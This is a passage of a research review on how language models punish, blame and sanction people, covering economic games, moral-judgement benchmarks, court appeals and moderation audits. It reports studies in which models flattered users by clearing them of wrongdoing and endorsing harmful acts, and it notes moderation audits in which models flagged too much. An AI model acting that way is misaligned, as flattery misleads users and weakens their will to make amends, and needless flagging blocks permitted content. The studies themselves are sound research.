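Teo (2026) tested punishment without a reward option in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a single-author working draft. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They are from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, first released in 2024, and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The rules followed those of Herrmann and colleagues. Four agents stayed in the same group for ten rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to every other member. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the member punished. The last column shows how much more punishment a member received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means agents punished high contributors more than low contributors.

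| Player | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | +0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | +0.54 |
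| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | +0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and lowered those of the six Qwen models by between 0.25 and 2.32. Part of this gap arises because people had more room to improve. Without punishment, their contributions had fallen to 3 tokens, while the models' contributions generally stayed level or rose. The 7B model was already contributing 15.56 tokens out of 20, so it could have gained at most 4.44. The effect in this human sample was also unusually large. Across the designs tested by Alsobay and colleagues, punishment raised average contributions by the equivalent of about 1.5 tokens out of 20. That is still an increase, which none of the Qwen models showed in this comparison.

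Punishing the wrong members could explain some of the decline. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, members who contributed more received more punishment, which gave them a reason to contribute less. Retaliation doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because the amount of punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models also punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against. The 7B model did the opposite in that round and began punishing high contributors only later.

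The 32B model punished low contributors more, as people usually do, but its contributions didn't rise. Teo found that models of every size mostly kept the same strategy throughout the game. If free riders don't respond to losing tokens, punishing them only makes the group poorer.

The results also depended on the prompt's word for the punishment. The table's figures come from prompts that used "deduction". Changing the word to "points" lowered the 14B model's final contribution from 10.29 to 5.92 tokens, a larger change than the option to punish had made. With "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than it did without punishment. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions across model sizes, and Teo warns that the targeting results changed with the wording too. The software that read the models' answers recorded any answer it couldn't interpret as zero punishment,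 so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

Bin Tareaf found a similar decline in a wider range of small models. He ran four-agent games under nearly the same rules with open models from several developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. He could compare games with and without punishment for nine models. In four of them, final contributions were significantly lower when agents could punish, in one case by 53% of their tokens. In the median model, at least one agent paid to punish in 97% of games, and spending on punishment averaged 2.5 points per agent per round.

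Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Heavy punishment may have driven contributions down, or agents may have punished more because contributions were falling. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Without the punishment option, the 8B agents contributed everything in the first and last rounds, and the 14B agents contributed exactly half. If they played the same way when they could punish, no agent was free riding by contributing less than the others.

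### What a count of punishments misses

Only one of these group experiments has a direct count of how often models punished. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, agents met in pairs, and one could give units to the other, who received double. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to give anything back. But donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that.

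After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations. In a second version of the experiment, donors could also spend units to remove twice as many from the recipient. The table shows how often they did this in five runs per model.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the punishment option on average final resources |
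|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Some increase |

Gemini punished more than 200 times as often as Claude, and its agents ended up much poorer than when they couldn't punish. Vallinder and Hughes call this over-punishment, by which they mean that it harmed the group. They tested no people, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini punished more than humans would.

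Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to earn more. But Claude punished in only 0.06% of encounters across five runs, or about five times at most, which is too few to have disciplined many free riders. The threat of punishment may have encouraged larger gifts, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The gain could also be due to chance, because even without punishment, cooperation took off in three of Claude's five runs and failed in two, so one or two luckier runs could have raised the average.

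At least some of Claude's agents also sanctioned free riders by giving them less. One of their later strategies started by giving away 62% of the agent's resources but gave much less to a recipient who had donated under 24% in the previous round. Like defecting against a defector, this saves the donor resources, so it isn't costly punishment. The 0.06% doesn't include these reduced donations, so it understates how much Claude's agents sanctioned free riders.

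Other experiments let agents punish but don't show how they used the option. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had ten agents fish from a shared lake and let them punish anyone who broke the group's rules. They compared models by how long each community lasted, not by how often its members punished. When fish were plentiful, DeepSeek-R1's communities often reached the 50-round limit, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. In a separate test with simple programmed agents, cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off partway through. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so it doesn't establish that the models' communities relied on punishment. Punishers also gave up nothing under the published settings, so even a full count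 of punishments wouldn't have measured the models' willingness to sacrifice something to punish.

Agents can also punish those who enforce a norm. Anagnou and Salge recount an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. In two of the ten runs with agents prompted to be bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated, and agents punished those who had tried to stop the cheating. A high punishment rate in those runs would have been a sign that the norm against cheating had collapsed.

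A low punishment rate is just as ambiguous. Qwen3-8B never punished, and its agents contributed all their tokens when punishment was unavailable. GPT-4o rarely punished, even though its agents regularly held tokens back. To tell such groups apart, experimenters need to record what each target had contributed and whether it contributed more afterwards, and also run the same game without the option to punish.

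## Are models harsh or lenient when judging conduct outside games?

In a money game, a player gives up points to punish someone. Outside games, people mostly ask models for judgements or predictions, such as how wrong an act was, how others will react to it, or whether a conviction should stand, and the model loses nothing whichever answer it gives. On these tasks, models have predicted more punishment than people did, but they have also found no fault with many users whose behaviour other people condemned. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what researchers asked the models and which people they compared them with.

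### Predicting how observers react

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on NormReact, their dataset of 450 short descriptions of everyday misconduct, such as a man wearing his friend's and his brother's underwear. The study covers only American norms. The human baseline comes from 871 online raters with an average age of 45. Each rater read three descriptions and chose what an observer would do and what an observer should do. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise the act or celebrate it.

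The raters answered for three kinds of observer: close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) and strangers. They chose "do nothing" 22% of the time for close ties, 38% for weak ties and 60% for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% for close ties to 12.5% for weak ties and 8% for strangers. One reason may be that people think a stranger has less right to intervene than a relative or close friend.

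Six models answered the same questions without personas: three leading models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). All six predicted sanctions in cases where people expected inaction. The largest errors involved gossip, which the open models overpredicted by as much as 66% for weak ties. The three leading models and GPT-OSS moved towards "do nothing" for strangers, but not enough to match people.

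The models were also harsher about what observers *should* do. People thought gossip was likely but wrong, and preferred restraint. The models replaced gossip with verbal confrontation, a more direct sanction.

This harshness doesn't always come from judging the act more harshly. The open models rated the behaviour as more wrong than people did, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings similar to people's. Claude Opus 4.5 rated it as less wrong than people did, yet still expected too much punishment.

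Several models also reacted too sharply to differences in emotion. People gradually became more likely to expect a sanction as the emotion they expected an observer to feel grew stronger, whereas these models were nearly certain of a sanction once the emotion was moderate. Similarly, in the onlooker games of Liu and colleagues, models went straight from accepting an equal split to punishing a slightly unequal one.

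Rai and colleagues also reduced the answers to whether an observer would sanction the act at all. They scored these predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses sanctions or predicts too many. The average was 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers, though another passage in the paper gives 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for weak ties. They conclude that models perform worst with strangers.

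The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a predictor that always answered "sanction" would show a similar decline as inaction became more common. Its scores would be about 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57 if everyone who didn't choose "do nothing" had expected a sanction. The answers themselves are better evidence, and they show that the models predict too much intervention.

The human baseline has weaknesses too. The raters predicted reactions rather than reacting themselves, and Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If these raters did so, the models were even further from real behaviour than from the survey. Singh and Garfield's Mentawai records, which show no direct punishment by third parties, support this possibility. However, raters considered only 73% of the acts morally wrong, so some of the inaction they expected may reflect approval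 or indifference rather than tolerance of wrongdoing.

The researchers suggest that the models learned from text that contains more outrage than restraint, or that later training rewarded decisive and disapproving answers, but they tested neither explanation. The first is plausible because people who hold back, such as someone who says nothing when a stranger jumps a queue, rarely write about it afterwards.

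### Endorsing a sanction and paying for one

Gemini 3 Pro expected too much punishment in NormReact, although it punished in only 13.2% of rounds in Lei and colleagues' onlooker game. These results are compatible because the model had to spend its own points to punish in the game, whereas in NormReact it predicted or recommended what somebody else would do, and any loss from punishing would fall on that person.

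The two studies also count different things as enforcement. NormReact counts gossip and avoiding someone as sanctions, which usually take little effort. The onlooker game offered only one sanction, which took everything the divider had and usually cost the onlooker something. A person who would complain about a stingy divider but wouldn't pay to punish one would seem strict in the survey but lenient in the game. So a model's opinions about punishment are a poor guide to how often it punishes when punishing is expensive.

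The sharing game in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* lets readers compare what models say about a person with how they treat that person. Participants decided how much money to give Person X, who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. In one condition, Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and in the other, that both were equally likely to be one.

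Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nothing to the Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to the one who treated the two equally. People also gave significantly less to the one who favoured the man. GPT-4o withheld almost nothing, giving averages of about 14 and 15 cents respectively. The models' money was imaginary, while people handed out real cents.

GPT-4o was more lenient than people with its money but harsher in its ratings of Person X's statement, so its generosity didn't come from a favourable opinion of Person X. Claude was harsh in both. The ratings come from a later experiment in which people and models first worked through a probability problem themselves, about a pilot and a flight attendant, then rated the statement for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave median ratings of 3 or 4, GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1.

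The models' disapproval was also more uniform than people's. When Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, people objected less than they had when it was about doctors, and their ratings for construction workers weren't significantly negative. Both models condemned the statement for all three jobs. The models seem to have followed a general rule against judging by sex, while people cared more about some jobs than others.

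This game can't measure the gap between endorsing a sanction and paying for one, because withholding money was free. Measuring that gap would require asking one model about the same offence in three ways: what others would do, what they should do, and how much the model would give up to punish the offender.

### Users who ask whether they were wrong

NormReact covers judgments of people who aren't part of the conversation. Models often have to judge the person they are talking to, and research on those judgments mostly reports the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user too much.

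*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. The researchers gave eight models 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the writer. The models found no fault with the writer in 42% of these posts on average, ranging from 18% to 65% across models. This estimate is conservative because the researchers counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as blame.

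The models were also gentler in tone. On a separate set of personal questions, they reassured the user in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for human advisers. They accepted the user's description of the situation in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for the advisers.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models cleared the writer in 51% of the condemned posts. The researchers also wrote 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the cases where they took an explicit position.

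This leniency can affect whether people put things right. In one of the paper's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they had been right than those who talked to a more critical one, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. An experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts found larger effects in the same directions. The Mentawai experiments found that repair is part of what people want from punishment. A model that reassures a wrongdoer can therefore weaken a norm even if it never has to decide whether to punish.

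Together with NormReact, these results suggest that models are lenient towards users and harsh towards absent third parties. This pattern would resemble GPT-4o's behaviour in Li and Shirado's games, where it nearly always punished someone who took points from a stranger but usually forgave its own partner.

### Leniency or favouritism?

The figures of 42% and 51% may overstate the models' leniency. Cheng and colleagues compare the models with a human rate that is zero only because they selected posts whose top comment blamed the writer. A new human judge would also disagree with some of those comments and so appear lenient.

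In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people about 100 posts from the same collection, and these people judged the writer to be in the wrong 61.9% of the time. Measured against the top comment, they failed to blame the writer in about 38% of their judgements, close to the models' 42%. The comparison is rough because some of the people were unsure, and because the researchers left out sensitive posts and showed each post with a reply that had to blame the writer. A model had written that reply for half of the posts. Still, the result suggests that models differ much less from ordinary people than from Reddit's top commenters.

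The study also tested whether models favour the user. The researchers gave each model the same conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral account of someone else's behaviour. A conflict scored 1 if the model blamed the person more in the neutral account, 0 if it blamed them less, and one half if its verdict stayed the same. The average is therefore

0.5 + (share blamed more − share blamed less) ÷ 2.

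A score of 0.5 means the model didn't favour the user overall. Three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Claude scored 0.47, so it was slightly harder on its users than on strangers. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, scored 0.56, so the share of cases where it was easier on the user was 12 percentage points higher than the share where it was harder.

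The newer models still agreed with Reddit's guilty verdict in only about half of the posts, and Llama 4 Scout agreed in fewer than one in five. So the three newer models were lenient by Reddit's standard, but they were equally lenient towards a person who wasn't in the conversation. That doesn't fit the idea that models are harsh only towards absent third parties.

Favouritism can return with a small change in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose to 0.56 when the researchers told it to show more openness to the user's perspective, but stayed at 0.48 when they had it settle on a judgement first and then soften the wording. Older models also take sides readily when a prompt assigns them one. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judged a dilemma's narrator more favourably when they imagined being the narrator and less favourably when they imagined being the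 narrator's opponent. That study did not include a human comparison.

### Asking for advice or a verdict

How a question is asked can affect a model's verdict more than who asks it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on posts from the same forum. When the prompt asked for a verdict, the models blamed only the narrator 38.2% of the time. When they received only the post, this fell to 9.2%. About a fifth of the answers to the post alone gave no verdict, and many offered sympathy and practical advice.

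The researchers balanced the sample across verdicts, so neither figure is a normal rate of blame. The two figures can still be usefully compared because the models judged the same posts. Across all the changes in prompt format, 1,715 judgements switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 switched the other way. Another model sorted the free answers into verdicts. Human checkers often disagreed about the exact category, but agreed much more about whether the narrator was at fault.

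Results from open-ended advice probably exaggerate how lenient a model would be as a moderator or judge, because those jobs require a verdict. The advice results also depend on the setting. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different levels of sycophancy in chat apps and in the programming interfaces researchers often use.

Models still answer inconsistently when asked for a verdict. Retelling a post from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%. Here too, the models didn't blame absent people more. After the retellings, half of which were in the third person, they less often blamed only the narrator or only the other party, and more often blamed everyone or no one.

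### When the user is clearly in the wrong

Models can also be severe with users who describe their own obvious misconduct. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios for a test called GAMA-Bench, each with a user who has done something wrong and asks for the model's opinion. In one, the user had secretly diverted money meant for winter feed for the bees they kept with their partner. Reviewers discarded any scenario that didn't show a clear violation.

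The researchers gave each scenario to ten models twice, once from a man and once from a woman. Another model then scored the answers. The table shows how often the answers placed full blame on the user.

| Model | Men, relationships | Women, relationships | Men, public conflicts | Women, public conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
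| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Average of all ten | 82.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

All ten models blamed men more often than women in both kinds of conflict. In relationship conflicts, the gap averaged 23 percentage points. Answers to men contained about three more punitive words, while answers to women contained more explanation and sympathy. The gap narrowed as the misconduct became more serious, but it didn't disappear. Asking smaller Qwen models to reason at length didn't reliably reduce it.

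The scoring seems sound. When Si and colleagues replaced the scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.4, the gender gaps went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Human readers who didn't know the user's gender usually agreed with the scores about which of two answers assigned more blame.

The relationship results may not come only from the wrongdoer's gender, because the victim's gender changed too. The male user had a girlfriend and the female user had a boyfriend, so the models may have been harder on men, more protective of women, or both. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed, and the average gap was about 6 points. That is the better estimate of the effect of the wrongdoer's gender alone, at least in conflicts of that kind.

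The study has no human baseline for these judgements, so it shows that the models treated men and women differently, but not that they were harsher than people towards either. NormReact offers a partial comparison, in which raters showed no robust difference in how they judged matched male and female wrongdoers. But those raters read about a third person with a male or female name, and the researchers warn that changing the name may have been too weak a cue.

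The results are evidence against a general leniency towards users, since even women in relationship conflicts received full blame in about 60% of cases. The clearest difference from the Reddit tests is that the GAMA-Bench users had done something obviously wrong, whereas the Reddit writers described disputes in which they thought they might be right.

### A defendant on appeal

Courts are the most formal setting for enforcing norms, and judges have begun to use language models. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

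In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment with 31 federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal came from a military leader whom a war crimes tribunal had convicted of aiding atrocities. Some versions described a sympathetic defendant who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and others described one who mocked the tribunal. An earlier ruling, or precedent, supported the conviction in half of the versions and undermined it in the other half. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

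The largest gap came when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 91% of students and 40% of judges did. When the defendant was unsympathetic and the precedent was the same, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 24 out of 25 times, and every judge did too.

When the precedent favoured the defendant, GPT-4o upheld convictions about 10 percentage points less often than the judges did, although a difference that small could be due to chance. It followed the earlier ruling and ignored the defendant's character, whereas the judges did roughly the opposite. Its harsher decisions when the precedent went against the defendant therefore seem to come from following precedent rather than from a tendency to punish.

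Whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge depends on how judges should decide cases. Formalists think judges should apply the rules regardless of how they feel about the defendant, and GPT-4o did better than the judges by that standard. Legal realists expect morality and circumstances to influence decisions, and may think they should. If they should, GPT-4o missed something that mattered.

To make the model more like the judges, Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them, and it upheld convictions more often than before. They also asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. For the sympathetic defendant whose conviction the precedent supported, it predicted that 18 of them (72%) would uphold the conviction, but only 40% of the real judges did. Like the models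 in NormReact, it overestimated how severe people would be, although its prediction was milder than its own unanimous decisions.

The comparison is limited because each version of the case had only about eight judges, who had an hour to decide. The full trial judgment was also too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so it worked from summaries it had written, though a check with other models largely confirmed its results. The task was to decide whether to uphold a conviction, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would choose longer or shorter sentences.

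Models may also respond more than people do to some irrelevant details. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were less swayed than people by prestige but tended more strongly to see victims as especially moral. Thinking highly of the victim could lead a model to punish the offender more harshly, but ratings of the victim's character don't measure punishment.

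### Posts and written work

Content moderation is closer to everyday enforcement, because removing a post is a sanction on its author. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) links the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used tool for screening comments, to a broader move towards moderation by language models.

Existing audits mostly find that models are too strict. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes an audit in which OpenAI's moderation system flagged more television violence than age ratings would suggest. Other audits found that automated systems were more likely to wrongly flag material about people's identities. The models were judging writers and speakers, not users asking for sympathy, so these results fit the idea that models are harsh towards third parties. But the audits compared the models' decisions with age ratings or content policies,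 not with human moderators' decisions on the same posts.

*The Gray Area* (2026) compares six models, including GPT-5 mini, with human moderators' final decisions on Reddit comments, including comments the moderators had disagreed about. Its main measure, another form of F1, doesn't show whether a model removed too much or too little, because a model that deletes harmless comments can get the same score as one that leaves abuse online. And where moderators disagree, a model can look stricter than one moderator and more lenient than another.

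Studies of grading have a similar measurement problem. Posner and Saran cite research in which models' grades for law exams had correlations of up to 0.93 with professors' grades. A high correlation shows that models and professors ranked students similarly, but it doesn't show whether they were equally strict. A model that gave every paper ten marks fewer than the professor did would still have a perfect correlation.

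*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) found that a model graded AI-written reports on possible racial bias in sentencing more harshly than people did, with scores 0.05 lower overall. The gap was largest on how well a report explained the limitations of its data, where the model gave 0.75 and people gave 0.94. The model was more lenient than people on how well a report explained statistical significance, giving 0.89 compared with 0.84. This is only indirect evidence about norm enforcement, because a low grade penalizes poor work, not necessarily a broken rule.

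### Does one pattern fit?

Llama 4 Scout best fits the pattern of leniency to users and harshness to others among the models in these studies. It favoured users over strangers who behaved the same way, and it rarely agreed with Reddit that a user was in the wrong. In NormReact, it rated other people's misconduct as more wrong than humans did and expected too many sanctions.

The pattern does not hold for the newer models that judged users and strangers the same way. It also does not hold in GAMA-Bench, where the models usually placed full blame on the user, or in the appeal, where GPT-4o's treatment of an absent defendant depended on the precedent.

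More of the evidence fits a different distinction, in which models tend to be severe when they have a clear rule to apply and lenient when a user wants advice about a dispute with two sides. This would explain why the same kind of user can be reassured about a Reddit dilemma but fully blamed for an obvious betrayal. It would also explain why GPT-4o applied precedent strictly, and the uniform condemnation of Person X. The best support is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, in which removing the request for a verdict cut sole blame by three quarters even though the posts stayed the same.

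This explanation is tentative, because no study here varied both the clarity of the rule and the type of question. It also doesn't explain the NormReact results well. Predicting what an observer would do didn't require the leading models to give a verdict, and they judged the acts no more wrong than people did. They wrongly predicted that people who notice a wrong will usually act on it.

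## How do model families differ, and why?

Models from five developers have played punishment games that allow at least a rough comparison with people. The table shows whether each model punished less often than people, more often, or about as often. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Developer | Onlooker game | Victim who can pay to punish | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Near (GPT-5), above (GPT-4.1) | Below (GPT-4o, o1) | Below (GPT-5 mini) |
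| Google | Below (Gemini 3 Pro), above (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Above (Gemini 2.0 Flash), near (Flash Thinking) | Above for a 10% offer, below for 20% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Anthropic | Below (Claude Sonnet 4.5), near (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Above (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), near (thinking on) | None |
| DeepSeek | Above (R1, V3.2) | Above (V3), near (R1) | Above for a 10% offer, below for 20% (R1-Distill 32B) |
| Alibaba | Above (both Qwen3-235B models) | Above (Qwen3-30B), near (thinking on) | None |

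In the onlooker game, Lei and colleagues gave people and models the same task, and "near" means within 3 percentage points of the human rate. The other two columns are rougher because their human figures come from separate experiments. Two thirds of Zurich students punished a partner who had exploited them. A model counts as near that rate if it is within 15 points, a wider margin because the student sample was small and punishing cost a different amount. For the ultimatum game, the baseline is that 56.5% of people across 15 populations rejected a 10% offer, and that people usually reject offers of 20%. Public goods games have no column because the group experiments didn't give punishment rates for both people and models.

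OpenAI's models show the most consistent pattern. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 mini all punished less than people did when treated unfairly. Results for Google's and Anthropic's models vary by game or model version.

### Developer and version

The sharpest difference between developers appears in Lei and colleagues' onlooker game. The six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic punished in 33% of rounds on average, close to the human rate of 35%. The four from DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 73%. The highest rate among the six was 49%, and the lowest among the four was 58%.

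Dividing the models this way accounts for about 75% of the variation in their punishment rates, compared with 51% for the curve that Lei and colleagues fitted to exam scores. Models with similar exam scores also punished at very different rates. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 12% on the exam and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8%, but Qwen punished in 83% of rounds and Claude in 36%.

This division was made after looking at the rates. If chance alone had set the order of the ten models, the four highest rates would still have belonged to just two developers about one time in 21. The two groups also differ in other ways. The six models are closed products of American companies, while the other four come from Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. Any of these differences could matter, as could the language of the training data. If more Chinese text made a model behave more like Chinese people,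 DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models should have come closest to this mostly Chinese sample, but they were the furthest from it.

Models from the same developer also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro punished in 49% of rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 13%, a gap almost as large as the one between the two groups' averages. The two Qwen models were 25 points apart. On average, two models from the same developer differed by 19 points, and two from different developers by 30. Knowing the developer helps predict a model's punishment rate but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

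The difference between the two groups disappears in another onlooker game. In Li and Shirado's experiment, models saw one player take points from another. Those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic punished about 89% of the time on average, as did those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished the thief 97 times in 100 with thinking off, but it punished in only 36% of Lei and colleagues' rounds. The theft was a clearer offence and punishing it meant giving up little, so even a lenient model might have punished it. Still, a developer's models don't seem to be consistently strict or lenient across games.

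Cooperation also depends only partly on the developer. In Affonso's published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among 25 models, but seven arbitrary groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% by chance. Anthropic's four leading models each cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while its two cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 2% to 54%.

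Affonso also compared the wording of the models' explanations for their choices. Anthropic's models resembled one another, but the OpenAI models he scored resembled other developers' models more than they did one another. Of the two developers, only Anthropic seems to have something like a shared style across its models in these games.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models might punish more or less than people, including a bias towards inaction, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, recall of famous experiments, and the prompt. No experiment has shown that any of these causes the differences between developers' models.

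### A preference for doing nothing

An onlooker who punishes a split changes the outcome, while one who accepts it does not. A model with a bias toward inaction would therefore punish less, regardless of how fair it rated the split. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) asked models to advise on realistic moral dilemmas or to answer as a person would. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first comparison with a representative sample of 285 people in the United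 States. Affonso reports an omission bias of 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In 404 Media's example, you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on the call rather than help, so answering "no" to both is contradictory. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that this bias and the preference for inaction both remained strong in models when the dilemmas were more natural, but not in people. Only the preference for inaction clearly applies to the onlooker game, where the options are "accept" and "punish" rather than "yes" and "no".

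*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias because the model chose inaction both times, even though the outcomes were opposite.

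The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% of pairs for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Google makes both models, so the bias doesn't seem to be consistent across a developer's models. Size mattered more than developer. In each of the three families that Lee and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had less bias. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose dilemmas on which AI personas based on five schools of moral philosophy disagreed. The average was 30% on these dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The researchers did not compare the models with humans.

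Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias, toward action, which fits its behavior in the punishment games. It chose to act in both versions of 23% of the pairs, and it punished every time in both of Li and Shirado's games with a separate punishment option. But a general preference for inaction doesn't explain why GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues also tested, paid to punish a thief 98 times in 100 and was lenient only as a victim.

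The effect of reasoning is another problem for the idea that omission bias is the main cause of leniency. Lee and colleagues found that the bias fell on average when models reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. If the bias were the main cause, reasoning should therefore increase punishment, but it reduced punishment in all five of Li and Shirado's pairs when the model was the victim.

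A preference for inaction could still explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's low punishment rate, but it can't by itself explain why DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models punished more than people. To explain the gap between developers, those models would also need less omission bias than the others. Lee and colleagues' results show little sign of this for Alibaba, whose two Qwen3.5 models had rates of 27% and 17%, in the middle of the range.

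### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions, give answers people approve of and, in many cases, reason at length. Each developer does this differently, so post-training is a plausible cause of differences between families.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as whether to accept a proposed split. They took the predictions from the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words, rather than from written answers. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or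 75%. They calculated the correlation between these predictions and what people did.

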